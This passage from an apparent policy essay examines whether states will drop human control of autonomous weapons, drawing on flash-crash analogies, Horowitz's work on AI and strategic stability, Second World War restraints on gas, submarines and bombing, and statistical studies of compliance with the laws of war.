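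Altmann and Sauer thought that swarms would encourage deliberate attacks as well. Swarms put no soldiers at risk, may be cheap, and are hard to defend against because they can strike from many directions at once. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, focus mainly on the absence of soldiers. They expect more low-intensity conflicts between well-matched powers, because a government that sends machines has fewer deaths to explain at home, and they fear that some of these conflicts will grow. The motive here is opportunity rather than fear, although a neighbour that follows the same reasoning has reason to be afraid. Lin-Greenberg, however, found that people retaliate less harshly for a lost drone than for a lost crew. Taking crews out of aircraft could therefore make clashes more common but each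 one less likely to spread, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### The flash crash

Writers on autonomous weapons often use examples from commerce of fast machines that went wrong together. Altmann and Sauer describe how, in April 2011, an out-of-print biology textbook reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Suppose one program always charges 30% more than its competitor and the other always charges 1% less. Each round then raises the price by about 29%, and a $50 book costs more than $1 million after 40 rounds. Testing either program alone would not reveal a fault. Nobody bought the textbook, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

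In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, share prices in New York collapsed, and computerised high-frequency trading played an essential part. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre warned that autonomous weapons could produce a "flash war" in the same way. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too quickly. Battlefields have no equivalent because, as Altmann and Sauer pointed out, no authority can impose rules on all states as one can on all traders.

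In other ways, fast automated systems are less dangerous in war than in a stock market. A price can fall as fast as programs can trade, but a drone has to fly to its target. At 100 kilometres an hour, it needs 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres. Two swarms already close together might destroy each other in seconds, but in most armies somebody would then have to order more drones forward. These delays give governments time, though they might use it to prepare a larger attack.

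Conflict between computer networks has no such pause, because a program that automatically hacks whoever attacked it can reach the other side of the world in under a second and does not run out of ammunition. Automated retaliation between networks therefore resembles the flash crash much more closely than a drone battle does. It could lead to a physical war if the program broke into computers connected with nuclear forces and the state that owned them mistook the intrusion for the start of a first strike.

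Machines can also exchange fire quickly without governments deciding quickly to go to war. The United Nations University (UNU) describes conflicts in which machines start, manage and carry out the fighting before a diplomat can pick up the phone. This could be true of a skirmish, but a war continues only if governments keep fighting it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that governments are unlikely ever to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make human leaders more likely to choose war.

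Suppose that two swarms fight over a border for 90 seconds and kill 11 soldiers, some on each side. People can decide what happens next, and each government has hours or days to think, but neither has a clear account of what happened. One government may say that its software malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes how hard it is to convince an adversary that something involving software was an accident. The leaders might then escalate deliberately. This seems to be the most plausible version of the flash war, and people would still have several chances to stop it.

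### What a rival can see

After such a clash, both governments would want to know whether a person had given the order. They could not tell by looking at the drones, because the difference might be only a software setting. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let foreigners inspect its weapons software, and even a state that did could change the setting back within minutes.

Hidden settings cause trouble when something alarms a state, because a rival that has kept human approval has no quick way to prove it. In the first version of the delegation game, a state delegates if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival has done so. A state that puts the chance at 10% has no reason to raise it merely because it cannot see the rival's settings. But if a jamming exercise near the border raises its estimate to 40%, the state will delegate, even if the rival has in fact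 kept human approval.

Hidden settings also weaken a government's reasons for restraint. A government may keep operators in charge partly in the hope that its rival will do the same, but the rival cannot reciprocate restraint it cannot see. Official statements do little to solve this problem. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether loitering munitions (drones that circle until they crash into a target) have been used without human oversight in real operations. They add that "human in the loop" used to suggest hands-on remote control, but increasingly describes a person who presses a button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. Two governments could therefore promise in good faith to keep a human in the loop and mean different things by it.

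In war, a state can learn some things about its rival's weapons that it couldn't see in peacetime. The army at the river crossing saw the enemy's drones attack through jamming, which suggested that they needed no operator. But a drone would behave in the same way if an operator had picked out a particular truck before the link failed and the software had only followed it. That would be a semi-autonomous weapon, and its owner would have kept human control. An army could wrongly conclude that the enemy had delegated, and delegate in response. So premise 1 may rest on a guess even in a losing war, when a state might seem to know what its rival is doing.

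Altmann and Sauer proposed a way to check for violations after an attack. Each weapon would carry a "glass box", so called because its design would be public. The state would keep a record of the data exchanged between the weapon and its operator just before an attack. The box would store the time of the attack and a hash, a short code calculated from the record that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If another government suspected a violation, the state would have to give the encrypted record to an international body.

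This could show whether a person ordered an attack last month, but not how the drones are set tonight, which is what a frightened government wants to know in a crisis. It would also deter secret delegation only by states that expect to answer for it later. A government that expects to lose office or the country within the month has little reason to care what investigators find the following year.

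### Unreliable weapons

An army can test its drones against decoys, bad weather and its own jammers, but not against the enemy's software, because it does not have a copy. Altmann and Sauer concluded that nobody could predict how two autonomous swarms would interact. Scharre similarly told 80,000 Hours that a system may do well in every trial and still behave unexpectedly when it first meets an enemy's system. The two pricing programs would probably have passed any test that involved only one of them.

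Haste increases this risk. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denied that the major powers were in an AI arms race, but he feared that even a mistaken belief in one could lead them to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) formally modeled states that must choose between safety and performance in a race to use a dangerous military technology. In their model, a disaster hurts every state, including those that were careful.

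A much simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this choice can go wrong. Two evenly matched armies can each field new software now or spend three more months on trials. Winning the coming war is worth 100 and losing it 0. Each army that skips the trials creates a 10% chance of a disaster that lowers both sides' payoffs by 100. Skipping them is worthwhile only if the head start raises an army's chance of winning by more than about 10 percentage points. Both armies finish their trials if it adds only 5 points, but skip them if it adds 30. When both skip, their head starts cancel out, so each still has an even chance of winning, but the risk of at least one disaster is 19%.

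With that 30-point advantage, the armies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would skip the trials even if it knew the other would run them. A claim that fear made a state cut its testing short therefore needs evidence that the state would have finished the tests if it had trusted its rival.

Unreliability also gives armies a reason to hold back, most obviously the risk to their own troops. Altmann and Sauer accept this even though they want a ban, but Horowitz emphasizes it more. He argues that militaries want weapons that work, and that a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well. He considers the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. Leaders also want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. He is writing mostly about nuclear forces, where a single error could be catastrophic, while the commander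 of a thousand cheap drones can tolerate more mistakes.

A commander's tolerance for mistakes also depends on how the war is going. Suppose that jamming stops 80 of every 100 supervised drones and the other 20 hit the enemy. Without supervision, 70 hit the enemy and 5 hit the army's own troops. In peacetime, a general who proposed removing supervision would probably lose his job. If his front is collapsing, he may accept 5 hits on his own side in exchange for 50 more on the enemy. Unreliability therefore strongly discourages delegation in peacetime but does so less in a losing war, though a commander would still refuse to delegate if the drones killed his own troops almost as often as the enemy's.

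Commanders may also fail to notice that a system is unreliable because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over better evidence. Horowitz cites several examples. In 2003, crews of American Patriot air-defence missiles trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results. In experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not pointed out and followed its bad advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

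These experiments weaken the case for human approval as well as for autonomy. An operator who trusts the machine and has only a few seconds to decide may approve nearly everything. The army then still suffers the machine's mistakes, along with the operator's delay, and may reasonably question whether human approval is useful.

### Second-strike capability and experience with AI

In a 2026 article, Horowitz tries to explain why some states might automate dangerously while others hold back. He was a Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, and he is more sceptical than Altmann and Sauer that AI must be destabilising. His subject is strategic stability, which he describes as a condition in which adversaries feel no pressure to start or escalate a war they do not want. He admits that militaries have used AI too little in nuclear systems to support even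 a weak empirical claim, so his conclusions are predictions.

His main prediction is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack), the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A state whose submarines would survive an attack can wait for people to check an alarm, but one that could lose its missiles or leaders in the first minutes may want a machine that reacts before anyone has checked. He expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. They may also be less willing to sign an agreement that keeps people in control of launches.

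Russia is harder to explain because it has a large nuclear arsenal, yet its officials have shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers with nuclear weapons. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional inferiority to the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a secure arsenal does not always produce restraint. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since either nuclear or conventional weakness can explain why a state automates.

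AI could reduce the confidence that the prediction depends on. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and seabed sensors might detect submarines passing through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that this will be decisive soon. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass the locations to its weapons, and hit the launchers before they moved. Sensors at sea would need better batteries, communications and software. He accepts that the danger would grow if AI and these other technologies improved faster than most experts expect.

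Leaders of a nuclear state might also fear a conventional defeat so quick that they would have no time to make a reasoned decision. They might then plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed, or give launch authority to subordinates in advance. Horowitz, who makes this argument, also offers the counterargument that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a quicker defeat need not undermine deterrence. That counterargument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because an attack on one force's command could disable the other's.

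He also theorizes that the danger of a given use of AI changes as people learn from experience how well it works.

| Stage | What people believe | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The system is better than it really is | They rely on it too early and miss its errors |
| Trust gap | The system is worse than it really is | They reject tools that could catch a false alarm |
| Calibration | The system is about as good as it really is | Both mistakes are least likely |

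Horowitz illustrates the trust gap with the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. An army can therefore lose lives by being too cautious. Horowitz considers the automation-bias stage the most dangerous. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were especially likely to be overconfident in it, so he recommends training operators and the leaders they advise. The order of the stages can vary, because an early accident may turn an army against a useful system, and some armies learn faster than others.

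An army that stops requiring human approval in the middle of a war may return to the first stage even if it has flown the same drones for years. Its crews know how the drones behave with an operator and may assume they will behave as well without one. An army that carries out thousands of strikes a month can correct such mistakes quickly, but only if someone records the failures, which a unit in retreat may not do. If Horowitz is right about the stages, the first weeks after delegation would be the most dangerous, which is also when the enemy is trying to work out what has changed.

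Horowitz develops Work's suggestion that autocrats may like autonomous weapons. A dictator who distrusts his officers may at first refuse to give machines any power, but later he may prefer them because they cannot join a coup or refuse an order to fire. If such a government stopped requiring human approval after a rival had done so, it could blame the rival for a decision it made to protect itself from its own officers.

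In Horowitz's theory, a state still fears its rival, but mainly because the rival could destroy its means of retaliation. Whether a person or a machine would order the attack matters less. This is close to Jervis's point that a state's vulnerability determines how long it can safely wait, and it applies to conventional forces too. An army that keeps all its drones at the front may lose them in the first 15 seconds of an attack. If it keeps three-quarters of them in scattered warehouses 100 kilometres back, it can lose the rest without losing the war, so it can let the operator take his 15 seconds.

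## Gas, submarines and bombing: restraints in two world wars

Before 1939, governments had tried to limit poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, all of which they regarded as barbaric. The Second World War, in which several states faced conquest, then tested all three limits. For each one, we can ask what the rule was, who broke it first, whether that state was losing, whether it feared or cited a breach by the other side, and what followed.

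### Poison gas

In a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, states promised each other not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. France and Germany joined, and Britain followed in 1907. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French trenches.

Germany was not losing at the time. Legro writes in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) that sceptical German officers agreed to try gas because its advocates said it would break the deadlock in the trenches. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile and that the Allies had used gas first. The French had used tear gas in 1914, but it was far weaker than chlorine. The German army would have wanted a way through the trenches whatever the French had done, so the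 accusation looks like an excuse.

Britain's response fits the argument about reciprocal escalation better. The day after the attack, Sir John French, the British commander in France, asked London for gas weapons to retaliate with. Britain had none ready, and its first gas attack came five months later, at Loos, where the wind blew some of the chlorine back over British troops. Britain decided to drop its restraint quickly, as premise 4 assumes a state can, but it took months to prepare the weapon. By the end of the war both sides were using gas routinely.

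In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states renounced the use of gas in war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined with reservations that released them from the ban towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies broke it. The reservations turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. Germany joined without a reservation, but when the Second World War began it exchanged promises with Britain on much the same terms.

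Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Neither victim could retaliate with gas. The main European powers never used gas against each other in battle in the Second World War, though Britain prepared to. In June 1940, when the British expected an invasion, Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using mustard gas on German troops as they landed, even if Germany had not used gas first. Churchill favoured the idea. This supports premise 3, that a state fearing defeat puts survival above a restraint, but the invasion never came, so nobody knows whether Britain would have used the gas.

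Germany is a harder case for the argument, because it was losing and still did not use gas. By 1945 it had made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent much deadlier than mustard gas. The Allies had nothing like it, but Hitler did not know that. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist from the company that made tabun, told him that the Allies could probably produce it too, perhaps in larger quantities. Hitler's mistaken belief about the Allies may have helped to preserve Germany's restraint, whereas in premise 1 a mistaken belief about a rival leads a state to drop its restraint.

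In the last months of the war the German army became more careful with gas. Legro found that the army gave chemical stocks priority for scarce transport and moved them rather than destroying them, so that the Allies would have no pretext for using gas themselves. In April 1945 an accident at a depot contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometres. The army proposed telling the Allies where its stocks were, but Hitler refused. Legro also mentions the historian Frederic Brown's suggestion that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that his officers and officials did not carry them out. If Brown is right, Hitler did gamble for resurrection, and the gamble failed because his subordinates disobeyed him, contrary to the model's assumption that generals obey.

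### Submarines

Long custom required a warship to stop a merchant ship and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. This was risky for submarines, which were easy to sink on the surface, and Britain made it riskier by arming merchant ships and sending out warships disguised as them. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, citing a British blockade that was keeping food out of Germany. American protests led Germany to restrain its submarines again, but in January 1917 it decided to sink ships without warning.

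The German army was holding its ground, but civilians were going hungry and the high command doubted it could win a long war. Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, calculated that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to make peace within five months, before American troops could affect the outcome. The political scientist Hein Goemans later interpreted Germany's conduct as a gamble by rulers who expected to lose power even after a modest defeat. Submarines exceeded the target that spring, but Britain organised its ships into convoys, and the United States entered the war in April. Germany had cited a British breach of a different rule. Britain was blockading with surface ships and did not need to sink merchant ships without warning.

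The London Protocol of 1936 reaffirmed the old custom in writing. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the people on board were in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Germany, Britain and the United States accepted it. Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and America. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, the German submarine U-30 sank the British passenger liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people. The submarine's captain, Lemp, said he had taken the liner for an armed ship.

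Britain treated the attack as deliberate and adopted defensive measures, some of which Legro thinks broke the spirit of the protocol. German submarine officers then cited these measures when they asked their superiors to lift the restrictions. By October, Germany was mostly ignoring the rules in its attacks on British shipping, and Britain began to do the same to German shipping in the spring of 1940. Of these cases, this one looks most like the spiral that theorists of the security dilemma describe. But Germany was not losing in 1939, and its submarine officers had prepared for a war on trade long before Britain adopted its measures.

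The United States dropped the rule within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Japan had crippled the American battle fleet but had not been waging a submarine campaign against American merchant ships, and the historian Joel Holwitt has shown that American naval leaders were considering dropping the rule before the attack. The navy took more than a year to use its new freedom well, because its torpedoes often failed and many captains had trained for cautious attacks on warships.

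After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the protocol. They did not count those breaches against him when they sentenced him, citing what the British and American navies had done.

### The bombing of cities

Governments never agreed a treaty against bombing cities, although Britain at one point considered giving up naval blockades in exchange for limits on air warfare. In September 1939 Britain and Germany each accepted that they would spare undefended civilians and cities if the other did too. Germany bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, but it is hard to say who broke this rule first, because historians still disagree about whether these were terror raids or permissible attacks on defended cities in an army's path.

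The restraint between Britain and Germany came under strain in May 1940. On 10 May, German aircraft that had lost their way bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. The German government blamed the Allies. The next night British bombers struck Mönchengladbach, perhaps by accident, and on 15 May the British government approved a wider campaign against Germany. Germany had said that its restraint depended on Britain's, yet it did not retaliate. One of Hitler's generals later recalled that Hitler attributed the raids to somebody losing his head in the battle for France, or to the British air force acting on its own.

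A German accident that summer, by contrast, led to reprisals. On the night of 24 August, twelve bombers overshot factories and refineries 20 miles east of London and bombed the capital by mistake, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day and sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London and sent the crews to the infantry as punishment, but after the Berlin raid he publicly threatened to wipe out British cities. Massed raids on London began on 7 September. Germany bombed Coventry in November, and in December Britain attacked the centre of Mannheim in reprisal.

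By 1942 Britain had another reason to bomb cities. In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant who had studied photographs from the raids, reported that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. Rather than give up night bombing, the government told its bombers in February 1942 to aim at whole cities, which they could find. When British bombers burned much of Lübeck in March, Germany replied with raids on historic English towns. Reprisals were still going on, but Britain had turned to bombing whole cities mainly because its bombers could not hit smaller targets.

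### Legro's comparison

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked why some accidents and ambiguous attacks led to escalation when others did not. His 1994 article compares Britain and Germany across all three restraints, using military records from both countries. Because all three cases involved the same two enemies in the same war, he argued, differences in the stakes could not explain the results. *Cooperation under Fire* (Legro 1995) also covers deliberate decisions and adds American and Soviet documents.

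Legro tested four explanations. The first was friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the confusion of battle, which should cause accidents wherever fighting is intense and information poor. The second was the security dilemma, under which states should escalate where striking first gives an advantage. The third was traditional organisation theory, which holds that all armed forces want freedom of action and prefer attack, so they should push to use any weapon they have routines for. Legro's own explanation was organisational culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. If a weapon suits those beliefs, he argued, the service will train to use it and treat an enemy's accident as a provocation. If it doesn't, the service will look for reasons to let the incident pass.

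Legro judged whether each explanation predicted an accident or escalation in seven cases.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain sinks its own submarine *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain spares the liner *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Germany sinks the *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
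| Britain, bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain, gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany, gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture was right in all seven cases, traditional organisation theory in three, and friction and the security dilemma in two each.

The submarine cases show how he reasoned. German crews had trained to attack trade aggressively and needed instructions on the treaty's procedures on the eve of war. Lemp came within 800 yards of the *Athenia* on a clear night, but falsely claimed that the ship was zigzagging without lights. Hitler and the head of his navy refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible, while Dönitz, who had trained the crews, thought it quite possible. British naval officers revered the battleship and saw submarines as a weapon for weaker powers. British submarine crews practised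 attacking warships, and their first mistake of the war was to torpedo another British submarine. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* met the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the law required. A German aircraft then chased the submarine away. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

British air officers had believed since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's morale, whereas the German air force planned mainly to support the army. Neither country's army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and German officers thought it would slow their advances.

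Both sides therefore played down incidents that might have started a gas war. Polish troops killed some Germans with mustard gas at a bridge at Jasło in 1939. The German Foreign Ministry wanted to publicise the incident, but General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, prevented it. In 1941 German commanders set aside five reports of Soviet gas attacks, although twelve of their soldiers had mustard gas wounds. In 1943 German bombs hit an American ship loaded with mustard gas at the Italian port of Bari, and the gas poisoned many people. The Allies censored the news at first. When they could no longer keep it secret, they prepared a statement that repeated their policy of not using gas first.

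The strength of a rule was a poor guide to whether it would last. The submarine rule was precise, and the major powers had reaffirmed it only three years earlier, but a German captain broke it on Britain's first day of war. The informal understanding on bombing lasted months longer. In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) compared the rules by how specific, durable and widely accepted they were, and again found that military culture explained more than these qualities did.

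### Fear, retaliation and defeat

The air force's culture alone cannot explain when Britain decided to bomb cities. On 7 May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. By 8 July he wanted an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers and saw no other way to win. The air force's beliefs had not changed in between, but France had fallen. Legro points out that Britain could have used its aircraft against the invasion fleet or in the Atlantic instead. So defeat probably made Britain more willing to escalate, and the air force's culture and equipment determined how it did so.

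The rule that states break restraints when they are losing also fits both bombing cases, because Germany was winning when it ignored the raids of May 1940. But the rule fails for German submarines in 1939, when Germany broke a restraint without being in trouble, and for gas in 1945, when Germany was losing but did not use it on the battlefield.

George Quester, another political scientist, thought that Churchill bombed Berlin to draw German attacks away from Britain's fighter force and onto London, which would make the raid a calculated risk by the weaker side. Frederick Sallagar objected that the fighter force was not yet in such a bad state on 24 August, and Legro found little direct evidence for Quester's theory. Legro suspects that Churchill knew the German raid on London was an accident but wanted an excuse to bomb Berlin, since he had asked in July about being ready to do so by 1 September.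 Legro also says that British intelligence may have intercepted Hitler's order not to bomb London. That claim should carry little weight, because it rests on an uncorroborated interview by David Irving, whom a British court found in 2000 to have deliberately distorted historical evidence.

Fear of retaliation is a serious alternative to culture as an explanation for restraint in using gas. Italy and Japan used gas against opponents who could not retaliate with it, while the states that could did not use it on each other. In 1942 British officers wanted to ignore Japan's use of gas in China because Japan might otherwise use it in India, where Britain was vulnerable. Legro replies that the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence against Japan in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. This is good evidence that they disliked gas, but it does not rule out fear as an earlier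 motive.

Legro's verdict on the security dilemma is also open to question. He reasoned that gas worked best by surprise, so each side should have rushed to use it first. But he also notes that an army could hold its gas back without losing it. A surprise attack would not have destroyed the enemy's ability to retaliate, so neither side needed to strike first, and Jervis's version of the dilemma would then predict restraint.

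Some of the other scores overstate how well culture explains the cases. The *Oxley* was a British submarine sunk by another British submarine, so its loss broke no restraint. Williamson Murray, a historian of the German air force, argued that it did have a strong interest in strategic bombing, and if he is right, the cultural explanation fails for German bombing. The American navy is a bigger problem. Legro himself writes that it neglected submarines between the wars despite their potential value against Japan, yet it abandoned the London Protocol on its first day of war. Britain's navy had a similar outlook and abandoned the protocol within eight months. Culture might explain why Britain took longer than Germany to do so, but not why both navies eventually did.

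Fear of an enemy's breach seems to explain retaliation better than it explains first breaches. Britain's gas attack at Loos and its raid on Berlin were replies to something Germany had just done. Germany was not responding to British use of chlorine when it used the gas in 1915, or to British attacks on liners when it sank the *Athenia*. Germany's unused gas stocks in 1945 are the main evidence that desperation alone is not enough to make a state break a restraint.

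### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Human control of drones resembles the submarine rule more than the ban on gas. An army that wanted to use gas needed special munitions, masks and trained troops, but a submarine captain who wanted to sink a ship without warning only had to skip a step that put his boat in danger. An army that stops requiring human approval likewise skips a step that exposes its drones to jamming. Following either rule adds risk to every attack, and a commander can drop either in a day. The failure of the submarine rule in both world wars should therefore count for more than the survival of the gas restraint in judging whether human control will last.

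If Legro is right, what drone crews practise should matter more than what their governments have promised. A force that trains with human approval switched off and learns the rules just before deployment would be preparing as the German submarine crews did. Military dislike may not preserve human control as it preserved the restraint on gas, because officers thought gas slowed them down, whereas autonomous drones are expected to speed them up. But drones may attack their own side, much as the chlorine at Loos drifted back on the troops who released it, and officers who have seen drones do this may resist using them.

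A state that used gas also risked retaliation with gas against its own troops and cities. The main risk of delegating to machines is that the enemy will do the same, which won't deter a state whose enemy already has. Soldiers at Ypres could see the chlorine coming, but a switch to autonomy is hard to detect. That might encourage suspicion, or let a cautious government assume the best, as the Germans did at Jasło.

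Legro's explanation depends on people interpreting reports. Halder had time to stop the Foreign Ministry from publicising the Polish gas. An officer would have no such time if two swarms returned each other's fire automatically. Horowitz also points out that machines cannot refuse an order. If Hitler did order gas attacks in 1945, he needed officers, depot staff and gun crews to carry them out, and they could refuse.

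## Statistics on restraint in war

Legro's comparison covers seven cases from one war, too few to tell whether states usually break rules because the enemy does, or whether losing states break more rules. Other political scientists have counted violations across a century or more of wars. Armies in those wars had no rule about human control of drones, so the researchers counted attacks on civilians, mistreatment of prisoners and similar acts.

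### Counting violations

The most detailed count is by James Morrow, of the University of Michigan, and Hyeran Jo. Their *Compliance with the Laws of War* (2006) describes a dataset of the twentieth century's wars between states, from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. They split each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other, and recorded separately how each side treated the other. Germany and the Netherlands, for example, were a pair from 10 to 14 May 1940. The dataset covers nine subjects: bombing from the air, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war, and the wounded.

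For each subject, they graded how serious, frequent and clearly illegal a side's violations were, and whether the central authorities had ordered them. They also graded the evidence. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, combined seriousness and frequency into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41% involved no known violations and 32% involved only minor or rare ones. Serious violations were common in 21%, and in the remaining 6% they were so frequent that the rule hardly mattered.

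Some of these grades are based on a single sentence in a history book. When the researchers knew nothing about how an army had treated prisoners, civilians or the wounded, they assumed that some of its soldiers had disobeyed orders and committed a few serious violations, because they thought this happens even in well-disciplined armies. They dropped a case only if they knew nothing about either side. So some comparisons below are between an army whose conduct was documented and one whose conduct was assumed.

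### Whether one side's conduct follows the other's

Morrow compared the two sides in 1,066 cases, leaving out declarations of war because nobody can reciprocate them. The percentages here come from his counts.

| Enemy's violations | This side committed none | This side's serious violations were common or worse |
|---|---|---|
| None known | 69% | 4% |
| Minor or rare | 25% | 23% |
| Serious and common | 7% | 54% |
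| So frequent that the rule hardly mattered | 3% | 60% |

Enemies tend to behave alike, but they could do so without reacting to each other. Suppose that half of the rules of war are easy and each side keeps them 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and each side keeps them 30% of the time. A side will then keep 75% of the rules that its enemy keeps and only 38% of those that its enemy breaks, even if neither knows what the other is doing.

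Morrow therefore estimated the effect of the enemy's conduct while controlling for the subject of the rule, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the war. A simple estimate would be too high because each side may influence the other, so he used a statistical prediction of the enemy's conduct instead of the actual conduct. If both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, an enemy's change from full compliance to none lowered a side's own compliance by about one level on the four-level scale. This is roughly the difference in compliance between the rules on chemical weapons, which states kept best, and those on civilians, which they kept worst. But his equations fit the data loosely, and he denied that states simply match each violation with an equal one.

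The grades cover whole wars, so they cannot show which side broke a rule first. He used the dates of first violations for that. He estimated that once one side had broken a rule, there was about a five-in-six chance that the other would break it within five days, and a 95% chance within a month. That would be very fast for a reaction, and some of the second violations were probably not reactions. For example, the dataset dates Turkey's first violation against Bulgarian prisoners to the capture of Adrianople in 1913, the first documented time Turkish troops took any. If two armies take their first prisoners in the same week and both mistreat them, the second will seem to be retaliating even if it has not heard about the first.

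Armies also hide what they do. The earliest North Vietnamese atrocity against civilians that Morrow could verify took place in December 1967, and he wrote that he would be surprised if it was the first. Missing an earlier atrocity can reverse the apparent order of events, which the two governments may have disputed from the beginning.

If states retaliated at all, they seem to have done so on the same subject as the original violation. He checked whether a side that behaved unusually badly on one subject had an enemy that behaved unusually badly on another, and found little more correlation than chance would produce. An army might therefore be more likely to delegate decisions to autonomous weapons because its enemy has done so than because its enemy has shot prisoners. There could still be exceptions, since he was looking for a regular pattern, and Germany did cite the British blockade when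 it began unrestricted submarine warfare.

States rarely kept a rule that their enemy was seriously breaking. Morrow lists 16 such cases, and in most the restrained side lacked the means to reply. North Korea, for instance, had too few aircraft to answer the bombing of its cities. He thought that about seven cases reflected a real choice. Five of those concerned the enemy's wounded, whom Israel in 1973 and United Nations forces in Korea continued to treat humanely. An army gains little by killing wounded men, so these cases are weak evidence that a state would give up something that helps it win.

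### What treaties change

In his 2007 article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow argued that a treaty works by making clear to each side what the other will tolerate. Ratification by both sides strengthened reciprocity, and in the 2009 draft he put the increase at between 28% and 162%, depending on the type of government and on whether the comparison was with cases where only one side had ratified or neither had. He found a smaller improvement in compliance. *Order within Anarchy*, the book that grew out of the draft, also reports that joint ratification strengthens both reciprocity and compliance.

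In one of his simpler comparisons, the apparent benefit of treaties mostly reflects how attractive bombing was. The comparison covers subjects on which ordinary soldiers have little chance to break the rules: gas, bombing, armistices and conduct at sea. Both sides kept these rules fully in 57% of cases if both had ratified the treaty, and in 37% if neither had. But no state has ever ratified a treaty on bombing, so all 80 bombing cases are among the 119 in which neither side had ratified. Without them, both sides kept the rules fully in 24 of the remaining 39 cases, or 62%. His fuller analysis, which accounts for the subject, is better evidence on whether treaties work.

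*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. Countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not kill fewer, even if they were democracies or if both sides had signed. The number killed depended instead on whether killing civilians seemed useful. States killed significantly more in long wars, in wars of attrition (in which each side tries to exhaust the other), in campaigns against guerrillas, and when they had expansive aims.

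The two findings can be reconciled. Morrow also ranked the treatment of civilians last of his subjects, and a treaty that makes enemies react more strongly to each other can lead to shared cruelty as well as shared restraint. Valentino and colleagues counted deaths, so they would see no improvement if the two effects cancelled out. The disagreement matters less for human control of weapons, because states have no treaty on it to ratify. Morrow also found reciprocity without ratification, though it was weaker.

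### Whether losing states break more rules

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, made the best-known statistical argument about why governments target civilians. He analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons. One was a plan to annex land and remove the people living on it. The other was desperation. As a war of attrition drags on, a state becomes more anxious to win and to reduce its own losses, and attacking civilians may force the enemy to give up. He illustrated desperation with Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War.

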